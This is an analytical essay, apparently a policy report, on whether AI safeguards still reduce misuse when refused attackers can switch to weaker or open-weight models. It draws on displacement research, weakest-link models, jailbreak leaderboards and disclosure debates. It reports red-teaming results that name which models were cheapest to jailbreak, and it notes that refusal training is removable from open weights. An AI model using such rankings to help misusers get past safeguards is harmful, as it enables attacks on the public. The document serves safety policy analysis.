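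However, threat reports probably make switching look rarer than it is, because a developer can watch someone who keeps trying but loses sight of them once they leave. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose other providers or open models to avoid being watched. The Boko Haram study has the opposite bias, because its subjects belonged to an organisation that had trained people to get round refusals.

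### Attackers who start with a cheap model

Some misusers may never be refused by a well-protected model because they start elsewhere. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attackers who use AI agents. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that it blamed the wide availability of hacking frameworks (programs that direct an AI model through the steps of an attack), together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

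Resellers sell access to a closed model's API, the channel through which programs use it, without the developer's permission. Buyers avoid the developer's identity checks and can replace a banned account by buying another. But the model is the same, so its refusals still apply. These buyers evidently want a particular closed model enough to break the rules, even though they could download an open one.

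The warning covers many more attackers than the Boko Haram study. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks, and the FBI found both criminals and state-sponsored groups using the most prominent framework, Artex. But the NCSC didn't say how many attackers there were or why they had chosen their models. Price could explain the choice just as well as refusals could, since an agent that runs continuously uses a lot of computing power.

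This is evidence that attackers use models outside the developers' control, but not that they switched because of refusals. The difference may not matter much for FAR.AI's conclusion, because Anthropic's safeguards can't reach an attacker who is using an open model, whether or not Claude refused them first. It does matter for judging what those safeguards achieve, because they neither stopped nor drove away people who never tried Claude.

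### How often blocked criminals find another way

Criminologists have long studied a similar kind of switching, which they call displacement. If the police put cameras in one car park, thieves may move to another, come back at a different time, change their methods or take up a different crime. For much of the twentieth century, many criminologists expected this and concluded that blocking opportunities would only displace crime.

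*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. Many evaluations looked for several kinds of displacement, meaning crime moving to other places or taking other forms, which gave 574 observations. Displacement appeared in only 26% of them. In 27%, crime also fell in places or forms that the project hadn't targeted. Thirteen evaluations had enough data to compare displaced crime with prevented crime. Where crime moved to other places, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction in the targeted area.

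A later review by Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) looked at policing concentrated on small areas. Crime fell in those areas and did not change significantly in the places around them, though the trend there was also downwards.

These percentages are the share of observations in which a researcher found some displacement, however small, so they don't mean that a quarter of criminals switch. Researchers may also miss displaced crime if it spreads thinly over a wide area. But the reviews refute the idea that blocked offenders always find another way to commit a crime.

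Displacement is usually partial. One reason is that the alternatives may take more work, pay less or carry more risk, so some people decide the crime is no longer worth it. Others had no firm plan and acted because they saw an opportunity. Spillover benefits seem to arise when offenders don't know how far a measure extends and become cautious in places it doesn't cover. Something similar could happen in AI if a person banned by one company assumed the others were watching too, though nobody has tested this.

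Switching to another chatbot takes much less effort than finding another unguarded car park, so displacement should be more common between models than between streets. But people don't always take an easy alternative. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) examines what happened when Britain replaced its poisonous household gas supply with a safer one. Suicides by gas in England and Wales fell from about 2,400 in 1963 to almost none in 1975. Total suicides fell by about 2,000 a year even though other methods remained available, so most of the people the change protected evidently didn't turn to another method. Suicide differs from an attack on others in many ways, but the result shows how much a small obstacle can matter when people act in a crisis.

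Terrorists seem to behave differently, switching to other methods when one becomes harder. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Enders and Sandler used statistics on international terrorism to examine what happened after airports installed metal detectors in 1973. Hijackings fell sharply, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Stronger defences at embassies reduced attacks on the buildings, but more diplomats died in attacks elsewhere. Enders and Sandler explain this by comparing terrorists to shoppers, who buy more of the alternatives when the price of one product rises. The figures cover terrorism as a whole, so they can't show whether any particular group changed its methods.

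Like Boko Haram, those groups had lasting aims, members to deploy and time to plan. The research therefore supports FAR.AI's premise for organised groups with a lasting purpose, but gives reason to doubt it for people acting on impulse.

Suppose a model refuses 100 people, 40 of them try another model, and 25 of those get the help they wanted. The refusal has still stopped the other 75, at least for now. But if the 25 include the most capable and determined people, it has prevented less than three-quarters of the harm.

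### What makes switching between models easy or hard

Almost anyone can name a second chatbot, but it takes more knowledge to choose one that will help with a bomb, and misusers share that knowledge. Staff at Moonshot, an organisation that fights online threats and is unrelated to the Chinese AI developer, told DW that they had seen extremists share prompts and links to conversations, and work out together how to get the responses they wanted from chatbots. Someone in such a group can learn which model to try next from others' failures rather than by their own trial and error.

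The same extremists split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. This suggests that price matters to them, but also that they value ChatGPT enough to pay for it when free chatbots are available. Even if the replacement is free, people who give up a preferred model may get worse answers.

Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return to the same company than to move to a new one. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can block accounts related to the one it caught, as well as that account itself. The user can still sign up with a rival unless companies share information about the people they ban. Groups with helpers abroad, or money to pay a reseller, can often get around the identity checks.

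People sometimes don't need to switch models, because the same model may refuse less often in another language. In the discussion with Byman and colleagues, the terrorism researcher Tricia Bacon said that early research had found models refusing much less often in Somali. Juelich added that models score fairly well in Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria, although Boko Haram apparently wrote most of its prompts in English and Arabic. A model that understands a language well but was trained to refuse mainly in English can help speakers of that language even if it looks well protected in English-language tests.

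Getting a new model to comply takes more skill than opening an account. Former Boko Haram members saw a shortage of technically skilled people as the group's main limitation. Running an open-weight model without its safeguards takes more skill than using a chatbot, though other people can remove the safeguards in advance and share the modified model.

The risk of being noticed can discourage a group from using AI at all. Bacon said the Somali group Al-Shabaab monitors its members' use of phones and the internet because it fears detection and American airstrikes. Boko Haram allowed only mid-ranking commanders and above to use the models, mainly because it didn't trust its foot soldiers. FAR.AI expects misusers who try several models to become more conspicuous. But each company may see only one or two odd requests, so spreading them across several companies may make a careful misuser harder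 to notice unless AI companies and intelligence agencies pool what they know. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert quoted by the Washington Examiner, wants a centre where they could do this.

### Which misusers switch

FAR.AI's premise is weakest for people who act on impulse. They are likely to use whatever chatbot is already on their phone, and a refusal may give the impulse time to pass. This makes the safeguards on the most popular chatbots valuable even if less-protected ones exist.

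But the first chatbot an impulsive person asks may not refuse. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that most of the popular chatbots it asked for help with violent plans gave guidance on weapons, tactics and choosing targets (Taipei Times, 2026). Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in more than half of their responses. The group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said that a user could go from a vague violent impulse to a more detailed plan "within minutes". Someone who was refused by Claude and then tried another chatbot would therefore have had a good chance of getting help.

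Whether people need to switch models also depends on the weapon. In Tech Against Terrorism's tests, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only around a third of those about edged weapons or buying firearms. People planning the simplest attacks would often not have needed to switch. The tests, which were in English, used single requests, so they can't show what people do after a refusal.

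Some people who act alone plan for months, which gives them time to compare models. According to Ingram, Tech Against Terrorism has logged more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted terrorism or mass violence, involving at least 11 different tools. That spread fits better with people using whatever they already had than with people usually seeking out the least-protected model, which would probably concentrate the cases in a few weak ones. But the number of tools alone isn't enough to tell, because popular chatbots will appear more often whatever their safeguards.

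Organised criminals are much closer to the people FAR.AI has in mind. They repeat the same kind of crime, so once they find a helpful model they can use it many times, and one member can share what works with the rest. They can also buy access that somebody else has set up. The NCSC's evidence shows that cheap open models and resold accounts are already part of cybercrime. Most established groups would probably change models if a refusal cost them money. But they probably wouldn't stay with a poorly protected model that did the job badly, because they choose tools for profit.

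The case of Boko Haram directly supports the premise that organised terrorists refused by one model will turn to another, and Enders and Sandler's work supports it indirectly. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorist organisations will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and other widely available platforms, so they will usually have a choice of models. Groups with less money or fewer trained people than Boko Haram may switch less easily.

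The most dangerous projects probably attract the people most likely to switch models after a refusal. Making a biological or chemical weapon takes many steps over a long time, and someone who gives up after one refusal was unlikely to finish. But a long project gives companies and police more chances to notice the people involved. Boko Haram's factions haven't obtained such weapons, although some former members told Juelich that they were open to using them.

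Steph Guerra, a researcher at the think tank RAND quoted in ADF Magazine, makes a similar distinction between misusers in biosecurity. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources. A well-funded group or a state is harder to stop, and may be deterred more by higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught.

States can switch more easily than anyone else, but they have less need to. The NCSC earlier forecast that only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to use AI to its full potential in advanced cyber operations by 2027. Such a state can run an open-weight model on its own computers or build its own. Yet the Chinese group that Anthropic caught chose Claude, presumably because Claude was good at the work. Strong safeguards on the best models can therefore make a state's operations somewhat slower and less effective, and expose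 them when the operators are careless. But neither those safeguards nor higher standards at the least-protected commercial developer would stop a state from using AI.

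## How the protection of separate models adds up

Some misusers, mostly in organised groups, turn to another model after a refusal. The importance of the least-protected model then depends on how separate companies' safeguards combine. In its subtitle, FAR.AI takes the most extreme view, that only the least-protected model matters. It had already written in 2025, before the leaderboard, that "we're only as safe as the most vulnerable model" (*Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*). That claim is nearly accurate for some misusers but badly wrong for others.

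### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished several ways in which people's separate contributions can add up to something they all share. Another economist, Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the distinction to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many people. Varian's example is a city that needs walls:

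- In the total-effort case, one wall defends the city, and its strength depends on the sum of the builders' work.
- In the weakest-link case, the wall varies in height, and the city is only as safe as the lowest point.
- In the best-shot case, the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, wrote the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where X is the protection that everyone gets and xᵢ is what person i contributes. The total-effort rule uses a sum instead of a minimum, and the best-shot rule uses a maximum. In the strong reading of FAR.AI's claim, each developer's safeguards are one xᵢ. Timm and colleagues use the same image when they write that attackers "search for the weakest link in security".

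Hirshleifer's example was a low-lying island where each resident builds a stretch of dyke. Once the sea rises above the lowest stretch, the whole island floods. Brooks objected in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that a resident could build a dyke around their own land and stay dry whatever the neighbours did. The same objection applies to some kinds of AI misuse. A hospital can patch its computers, but people can't protect themselves from a new pathogen as easily, so the weakest-link rule fits biological attacks better than cyberattacks.

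Attackers, by contrast, need only one success. Kovenock and Roberson quote the IRA's message after it failed to kill Margaret Thatcher: "We only have to be lucky once". *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a contest between defenders who follow the weakest-link rule and attackers who follow the best-shot rule. In its solution, only one attacker contributes any effort. Groups that share jailbreaks could work similarly. Once one member finds a working jailbreak, the others don't need to search, so the group's chance of success depends on its most skilled member.

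Many real cases fall between the weakest-link and best-shot rules. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) calls these cases "weaker link" and "better shot". In a weaker-link case, the lowest contributions matter most, but the others still count. Frontier models fit this description because someone who fails to misuse a well-protected model may never try a poorly protected one.

### A misuser who tries models in turn

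A misuser who tries one model after another succeeds with probability

P = r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + r₃p₃ + …

Here pₖ is the chance of breaking the k-th model they try, and rₖ is the chance that they get as far as trying it. Everyone reaches the first model, so r₁ = 1. To reach the next one, they must fail at the current one and carry on:

rₖ₊₁ = rₖ × (1 − pₖ) × (1 − s)

where s is the chance that a failure ends the attempt, for instance because the misuser gives up or gets caught. The chance pₖ covers everything they try on that model, including new pretexts and second accounts.

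To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are four models. A misuser has a 2% chance of breaking each of the two strong ones and a 60% chance of breaking each of the two weak ones. Each failure has a 30% chance of ending the attempt.

If misusers know which models are weak and start there, 60% succeed on the first attempt. Of the 40% who fail, 70% carry on, so 28% of all misusers try the second weak model. 60% of those succeed, which adds another 17 percentage points. Only 8% try a strong model, which adds almost nothing, so the overall success rate is about 77%.

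If the misuser starts with the strong models, the first two attempts add only 2 and 1.4 percentage points to the chance of success. 47% of such misusers are still trying when they reach the first weak model. The two weak models then add 28 and 8 points, so the total chance is about 40%.

The table gives the misuser's chance of success after various changes to the models.

| Change | Starts with the weak models | Starts with the strong models |
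|---|---|---|
| No change | 77% | 40% |
| Both strong models become unbreakable | 77% | 38% |
| One weak model becomes as hard to break as the strong ones | 61% | 24% |
| Both weak models do | 5% | 5% |
| Both strong models become as easy to break as the weak ones | 83% | 83% |
| Failing at a strong model ends the attempt 50% of the time | 77% | 21% |

The strong reading of FAR.AI's argument is almost right for a misuser who starts with the weak models. If two developers with stronger safeguards made them perfect, the misuser's chance of success would barely fall, while improving the safeguards on the weak models would reduce it sharply.

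The other column gives less support to FAR.AI's claim that strong safeguards at some developers add little. If the two developers with strong safeguards had never built them, the chance would be 83% instead of 40%. Making their models unbreakable would lower the 40% by only two points because their safeguards are already good.

Refusing the last 2% of requests does little for the public when weaker models are available. The last row suggests that a well-protected developer could achieve much more by making it more likely that a failed attempt ends a misuser's efforts. The developer might do this by spotting suspicious users sooner, reporting the most dangerous to the police and warning other companies about them. These steps would do nothing about misusers who go straight to a weak model.

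### How far failures at one model predict failures at the next

In the example, a misuser who fails with one weak model has the same 60% chance of succeeding with the next as anyone else. The whole set is therefore less safe than its least-protected model, because a misuser who can try two such models is more likely to succeed than one who can try only one.

In practice, the same skills and jailbreaks may work on both weak models. In the extreme case, 60% of misusers could break both weak models, the rest could break neither, and anyone able to break a strong model could also break the weak ones. Misusers who started with the weak models would then succeed exactly 60% of the time, and the weakest-link rule would hold exactly. Fixing only one of the weak models would not lower that rate, because everyone who could have broken it could also break the other.

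FAR.AI's results suggest that the models' weaknesses partly overlap. Timm and colleagues found that some jailbreak techniques raised the success rate on both Grok and Gemini across the risk domains, while others did so only in some cases. The more the weaknesses overlap, the less one developer can achieve by fixing its model alone, and the more it matters that all the weak models improve. This supports the launch post's phrase "weakest collection" over its subtitle.

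### When only the least-protected model counts

The strong reading of FAR.AI's argument holds only if misusers know which model is least protected and can easily switch to it, and if that model is as capable as the alternatives for what they want to do.

Patience and knowing where to start can partly replace each other. If failures never ended an attempt, the misuser in the example would succeed 85% of the time whatever order they chose, because they would eventually reach the weak models. If the first failure always ended the attempt, only the first model would matter, and the chance of success would be 60% or 2%, depending on which model they tried first. A group like Boko Haram is closer to the first case, and someone acting on impulse is close to the second.

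The condition about capability is different, because neither knowledge nor patience can make up for a model that can't do the job. A poorly protected model that gives a misuser no uplift drops out of the formula. If the two weak models in the example couldn't provide the help, that would leave the two strong ones, and even a misuser who went straight to them would succeed only about 3% of the time. Making the strong models unbreakable would then reduce that chance to zero, whereas it made almost no difference when the weak models could help.

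Safety against a particular misuse depends on the least-protected model among those that can give the help the misuser wants. Dozens of models, many of them old or open-weight, may be able to help with a simple explosive, while only the two or three most capable models in the world may be able to help with the hardest steps in making a biological weapon. The least-protected model therefore differs from one task to another, and a single ranking across all five domains can identify the wrong one.

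The set of available models also grows over time. When a developer releases the first model with a dangerous ability, only that model's safeguards matter for that ability, because nobody can get the same help elsewhere. Those safeguards lose much of their value once a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. How long they protect the public by themselves depends on how far ahead of its rivals the developer is.

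That lead seems to be short. Two weeks before FAR.AI's launch, F5 Labs (2026) reported that the latest flagship models scored between roughly 38% and 53% on average performance. Their scores on its security index ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. F5 Labs concluded that "capability is converging across providers but security is not." This supports the condition of equal capability only loosely, because average performance covers many tasks unrelated to weapons, and the difference between 38% and 53% could matter for the hardest tasks.

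### Models that are safe only on their own

The formula applies to a misuser who needs one model to do the whole job. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that misusers can combine safe models to get harmful results that none of the models would produce alone, so a set of models can be less safe than its least-protected member.

Developers' safety policies mostly overlook this problem. According to *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), they focus on attacks against a developer's own models and theft of those models, and don't address combinations of models. FAR.AI's test also leaves out combinations, as would any minimum standard that examines one model at a time. Jones and colleagues recommend testing models together and continuing after release, because a new model from one company can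 change what people can do with an older one from another. A developer can't do this testing properly without access to its rivals' models.

### Whether a public ranking helps misusers

Publishing a list of the least-protected models looks dangerous if knowing where to start helps misusers. In the example, it raises the chance of success from 40% to 77% for anyone who would otherwise have started with a strong model. Three days after the launch, a Russian security news site reported the ranking under the headline *Инструкция по созданию ядерной бомбы за 58 долларов* ("Instructions for building a nuclear bomb for $58") (Antipov, 2026). The $58 was the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok, and FAR.AI had put no price on bomb instructions. But a misuser who read only the headline would still have learned that some model was cheap to break.

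As a precaution, FAR.AI redacted details of the successful jailbreaks from the public report and, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, held some attacks back. It also sent the unredacted report to frontier companies before publication, partly so they could improve their security. Others can request that version by giving their name, organisation and intended use, but Timm and colleagues limit access to government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers.

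These precautions keep the method from misusers, but the objection is to naming the models. A misuser who knows that Grok 4.5 is the easiest of the four to break can look for a jailbreak without FAR.AI's help. The launch post says that people can find building blocks for some of the working jailbreaks online in about 15 minutes.

The advance notice was also short. FAR.AI began testing Grok 4.5 no earlier than 13 July, so SpaceXAI had the results for at most 16 days before the launch. Timm and colleagues say the most robust safeguards they tested seem to have taken more than a year to develop.

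A better reply is that many misusers could already find out which models were weak, so taking down FAR.AI's leaderboard would hide very little. F5 Labs published its comparison before FAR.AI did, and Cisco runs a public leaderboard that compares the security of models side by side. Gray Swan has since started publishing jailbreak rates for 54 models.

Organised groups need such rankings least because they can test models themselves, and people acting on impulse are unlikely to read a technical ranking first. The ranking is probably most useful to someone in between, such as a person who plans an attack alone over several months and has time to look things up but nobody to ask.

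Publication can also reduce misuse by getting developers to fix their models. In the example, fixing both weak models lowers the chance of success to 5% for everyone. In the worst case for publication, every misuser would have started with the strong models, and the ranking sends them all to the weak ones. Their chance of success rises from 40% to 77%, then falls to 5% once both models are fixed. Publication still does more good than harm overall if it gets both models fixed within a little under half the time the weaknesses would otherwise have lasted.

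If only one weak model improves, informed misusers go to the other and succeed 61% of the time, compared with 40% without the ranking. Publication then does more good than harm only if about 58% or more of misusers already knew where to start. A ranking that embarrasses only one company into acting could therefore do net harm.

FAR.AI argues for going public partly because private warnings have achieved little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the two developers at the bottom of the July ranking, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* notes that developers don't have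 to publish the results of their own safety tests.

### What software security has learned about disclosure

Software researchers have argued about the same problem for decades. Someone who finds a flaw can tell everybody at once (full disclosure) or tell the vendor first and the public later (coordinated disclosure). Full disclosure puts pressure on the vendor but also informs attackers before anyone has a fix.

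Ransbotham and Mitra's 2016 LSE article, *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, compared attacks with and without full disclosure, using 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms. With full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more targets, but they also ended sooner. The total number of attacks was about the same either way. If AI is similar, a public ranking mostly makes misuse happen sooner. But the attacks on software ended because vendors and users fixed the flaws, and a jailbreak keeps working unless the developer blocks it.

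Research on exploits (working code that takes advantage of a flaw) supports FAR.AI's decision to redact. SC Magazine's *Publishing exploits early doesn’t encourage patching or help defense, data shows* describes a study that found a good deal of danger and little benefit in publishing exploits before a fix is available.

The closest parallel to naming a weak model without giving the method is a policy at Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The team gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would also disclose the existence of each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. According to Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the notice gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline.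 The security expert Bruce Schneier had "mixed feelings" about the change. SecurityWeek's *Google Project Zero Tackles Upstream Patch Gap With New Policy* reported that it was not expected to affect how often attackers exploit new flaws. Google evidently kept the policy, since Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* was still listing new reports in November 2026.

An attacker can learn more from FAR.AI's ranking than from these notices. From one recent entry, an attacker learns only that Apple received a report about "macOS Frameworks" on 30 October, and still has to find one flaw in a huge amount of code. Someone who reads that Grok 4.5 has weak safeguards has a much easier search, because about one in 16 of FAR.AI's random combinations was a universal jailbreak for it.

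On the other hand, fixes reach users faster in AI than in other software. Project Zero allows an extra 30 days for people to install a fix, and Willis points out that a flaw isn't fixed until they do. The developer of a closed model can change its safeguards for every user at once, so there is little reason to keep a weakness secret once a fix exists.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report Google's view that fixing jailbreaks needs "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. If they are right, a few weeks' notice may be enough to fix the specific vulnerabilities that FAR.AI found, though not to build safeguards as good as Anthropic's.

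A 90-day wait would also suit AI poorly because developers replace their models so quickly. Grok 4.3 was SpaceXAI's latest model when FAR.AI began testing, and Grok 4.5 replaced it within two weeks. After 90 days, the ranking might describe models that few people still used. Sixteen days is still short, and a few more weeks would have given the two weakest developers more time to act without making the results much less current.

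Grok's score on F5's index has risen steeply since July, so SpaceXAI may well have improved its safeguards. Public rankings may have contributed, but SpaceXAI had already strengthened Grok's biology safeguards before FAR.AI published its ranking.

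## Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove

FAR.AI's July leaderboard covered four closed models, whose developers can still fix the weaknesses it found. But FAR.AI argues that safety depends on the least-protected capable model that a misuser can reach. That model may be one that anyone can download, in which case better safeguards on Grok or Gemini would achieve little. The developer of an open-weight model also can't recall or fix the copies that people have already made.

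In the earlier example with invented numbers, making two weak closed models as hard to break as two strong ones cut every misuser's chance of success to 5%. Suppose misusers can also use an open-weight model that is capable enough for the task, and have a 95% chance of getting past its safeguards. Those who try it first succeed about 98% of the time before the weak closed models are strengthened and 95% of the time afterwards. Those who start with the strong closed models and try the open one last succeed 43% of the time before and 26% afterwards.

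Here too, a model that can't do the task doesn't affect the calculation, so the objection depends on both how capable open-weight models are and how poorly protected they are.

### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

A closed model runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests and answers, monitor the model's reasoning, ban suspicious users and block new jailbreaks.

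People who download a model's weights (its parameters) can run it on their own hardware, where the developer can't see how they use it. The developer can supply a filter with the model, but the filter is a separate program that users can leave out. Refusal training comes with the weights, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Reversing it may make a very large model somewhat less capable.

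Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of downloading them. The host could add its own filters and bans, but someone who wants to misuse a model can look for a host that doesn't.

### FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

When FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, the model refused every harmful request made directly. *Security Stress Test* reports three attacks that succeeded 98% to 100% of the time and took an attacker between 15 minutes and two and a half hours. The quickest was a jailbreak posted on social media for an older DeepSeek model, and it worked without changes.

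Attacks that succeed this often would easily pass the leaderboard's 75% bar for a universal jailbreak, though the two tests used different requests. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the jailbreak tax gave little protection here.

FAR.AI ran these attacks through DeepSeek's own online service, not on a downloaded copy. DeepSeek could have put filters around that service, as Anthropic and OpenAI do around theirs. The result therefore reflects weak protection that DeepSeek could have strengthened, and a minimum standard could require it to do so. But the standard wouldn't affect anyone who had already downloaded the model.

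In November, FAR.AI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but one short, reusable attack raised that to as much as 99.4%. FAR.AI published the result on 9 November, five days after Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights. Even if Moonshot trained a better-protected version the next day, people could keep using the old one.

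Some open-weight models refuse harmful requests more reliably. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks, and that the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software but had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the test.

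CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training intact. Anyone running their own copy can remove the refusals, so CAISI treats the results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse. An open-weight model's refusals matter for people who use it unmodified, but much less for someone with some technical skill who wants to misuse it.

### How far open-weight models trail

The usual way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to find the closed model that performs about as well as the best open one and count the months between their releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The average lag was four months, compared with three in its previous estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

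Epoch's test is lenient because it counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score higher, the lag grows to six months.

Epoch gives two reasons why even that estimate may be too short. First, leading companies don't always release their best models, though this hardly matters here because misusers can't reach those models. Second, and more important, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve their scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern, with a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

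By DeepSeek's own figures, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. But CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that weren't public, put the lag at about eight months. Moonshot's report that K3.1 Pro scores within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test calls for similar caution, because it also relies on the developer's own figures.

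Estimates for cyber skills are more consistent. AISI tested individual skills on 70 tasks, the hardest of which require more than ten years' experience. It also tested longer attacks on simulated company networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists Epoch's cyber estimate, which was updated on 16 October.

| What the test measured | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ability (Epoch AI) | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
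| Overall ability (CAISI) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | About 8 |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| Cyber (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| Cyber (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Cyber (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

It's unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a cyber lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, and found that it had since narrowed. But closed models improved sharply in April 2026, and AISI warned that open models might not improve as much. Epoch's longer figure for October may mean that they hadn't yet caught up with that improvement.

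A lag in months can also hide large differences between subjects. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on building attacks from known software flaws, while three leading American models scored between 38% and 57%. On graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, it scored 91%, close to the American models' 91% to 96%. These results suggest that open-weight models are closer to the frontier in scientific knowledge than in hacking, though such knowledge is only part of what a weapon-maker would need.

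### What a four-month lag is worth

The reply to the objection is that open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders time. While only closed models can do a dangerous task, safeguards can keep that ability from people who would misuse it, and AISI describes this period as a chance for cyber defenders to prepare. But defenders have this time only as long as every closed model ahead of the open ones is well protected.

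Suppose that on 1 January a closed developer releases the first model that can do some dangerous task, and that open-weight models catch up on 1 May.

| Closed models | Misusers get the ability on | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| All are well protected | 1 May | 4 months |
| A poorly protected rival catches up on 1 March | 1 March | 2 months |
| The first model is itself poorly protected | 1 January | None |

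The delay ends with the release of the first poorly protected closed model or the first open-weight model, whichever comes sooner. A minimum standard for closed models can therefore add at most four months of delay for each new ability. The standard also has to apply from the day a model is released, because every unprotected week shortens the delay.

Stronger safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro would have done most of their good in the spring of 2026, before open-weight models caught up. Google DeepMind released the model on 19 February, when its score on Epoch AI's index was about level with the best models of the day. Open-weight models would have caught up around 19 June if they lagged by four months, nearly six weeks before FAR.AI published its leaderboard, or in August if they lagged by six. Grok 4.5 came out only in July, so if it was close to the frontier, strengthening its safeguards quickly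 could still have given several months of protection.

A four-month lead can help defenders considerably in cybersecurity. Project Zero gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the fix, a total of about four months. Defenders who use the best closed models to search for flaws could therefore complete about one round of finding, fixing and updating before attackers have an equally good open model.

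The four-month lag between closed and open-weight models is harder to use in biology. Developing and distributing a vaccine took much longer than that even during the COVID-19 pandemic, and nobody can prepare one for a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. The lag is probably more useful as a warning. Once a closed model can give serious help with a biological weapon, governments and developers of open-weight models have a few months to decide what to do about the next open release.

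There is a second lag before home computers can run models as capable as the largest open ones. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, has nearly three trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up almost three terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less. Until smaller models catch up, most people who want to use the largest open models have to rent computing power, and the companies that provide it could still refuse dangerous customers.

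### Dangerous abilities that are already freely available

A delay doesn't help with abilities that open-weight models already have. In July, the British and American institutes tested whether Kimi K3 could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

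The best closed models completed the same attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. An attacker could make up for some of this difference by trying again. If each attempt with Kimi K3 has a one in ten chance of succeeding, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success, roughly the same as one attempt with the best closed models. But the simulated network had nobody defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, each failed attack would give the victim a chance to notice, so a closed model that works the first time is still more useful to an attacker.

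But the open-weight models cost less to run. AISI estimated that a long run on one of these simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Criminals who attack many weak targets may prefer a cheap model even if it often fails, which could help explain why the NCSC's November warning mentions cheap open models.

Attackers can also use open-weight models to exploit a flaw before defenders finish distributing the fix. Firefox's developers publish changes to the web browser's code before users receive the update. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker with a model like that doesn't have to find the flaw, because the fix shows where it is. Four months of preparation will help defenders less unless software companies get updates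 to users faster.

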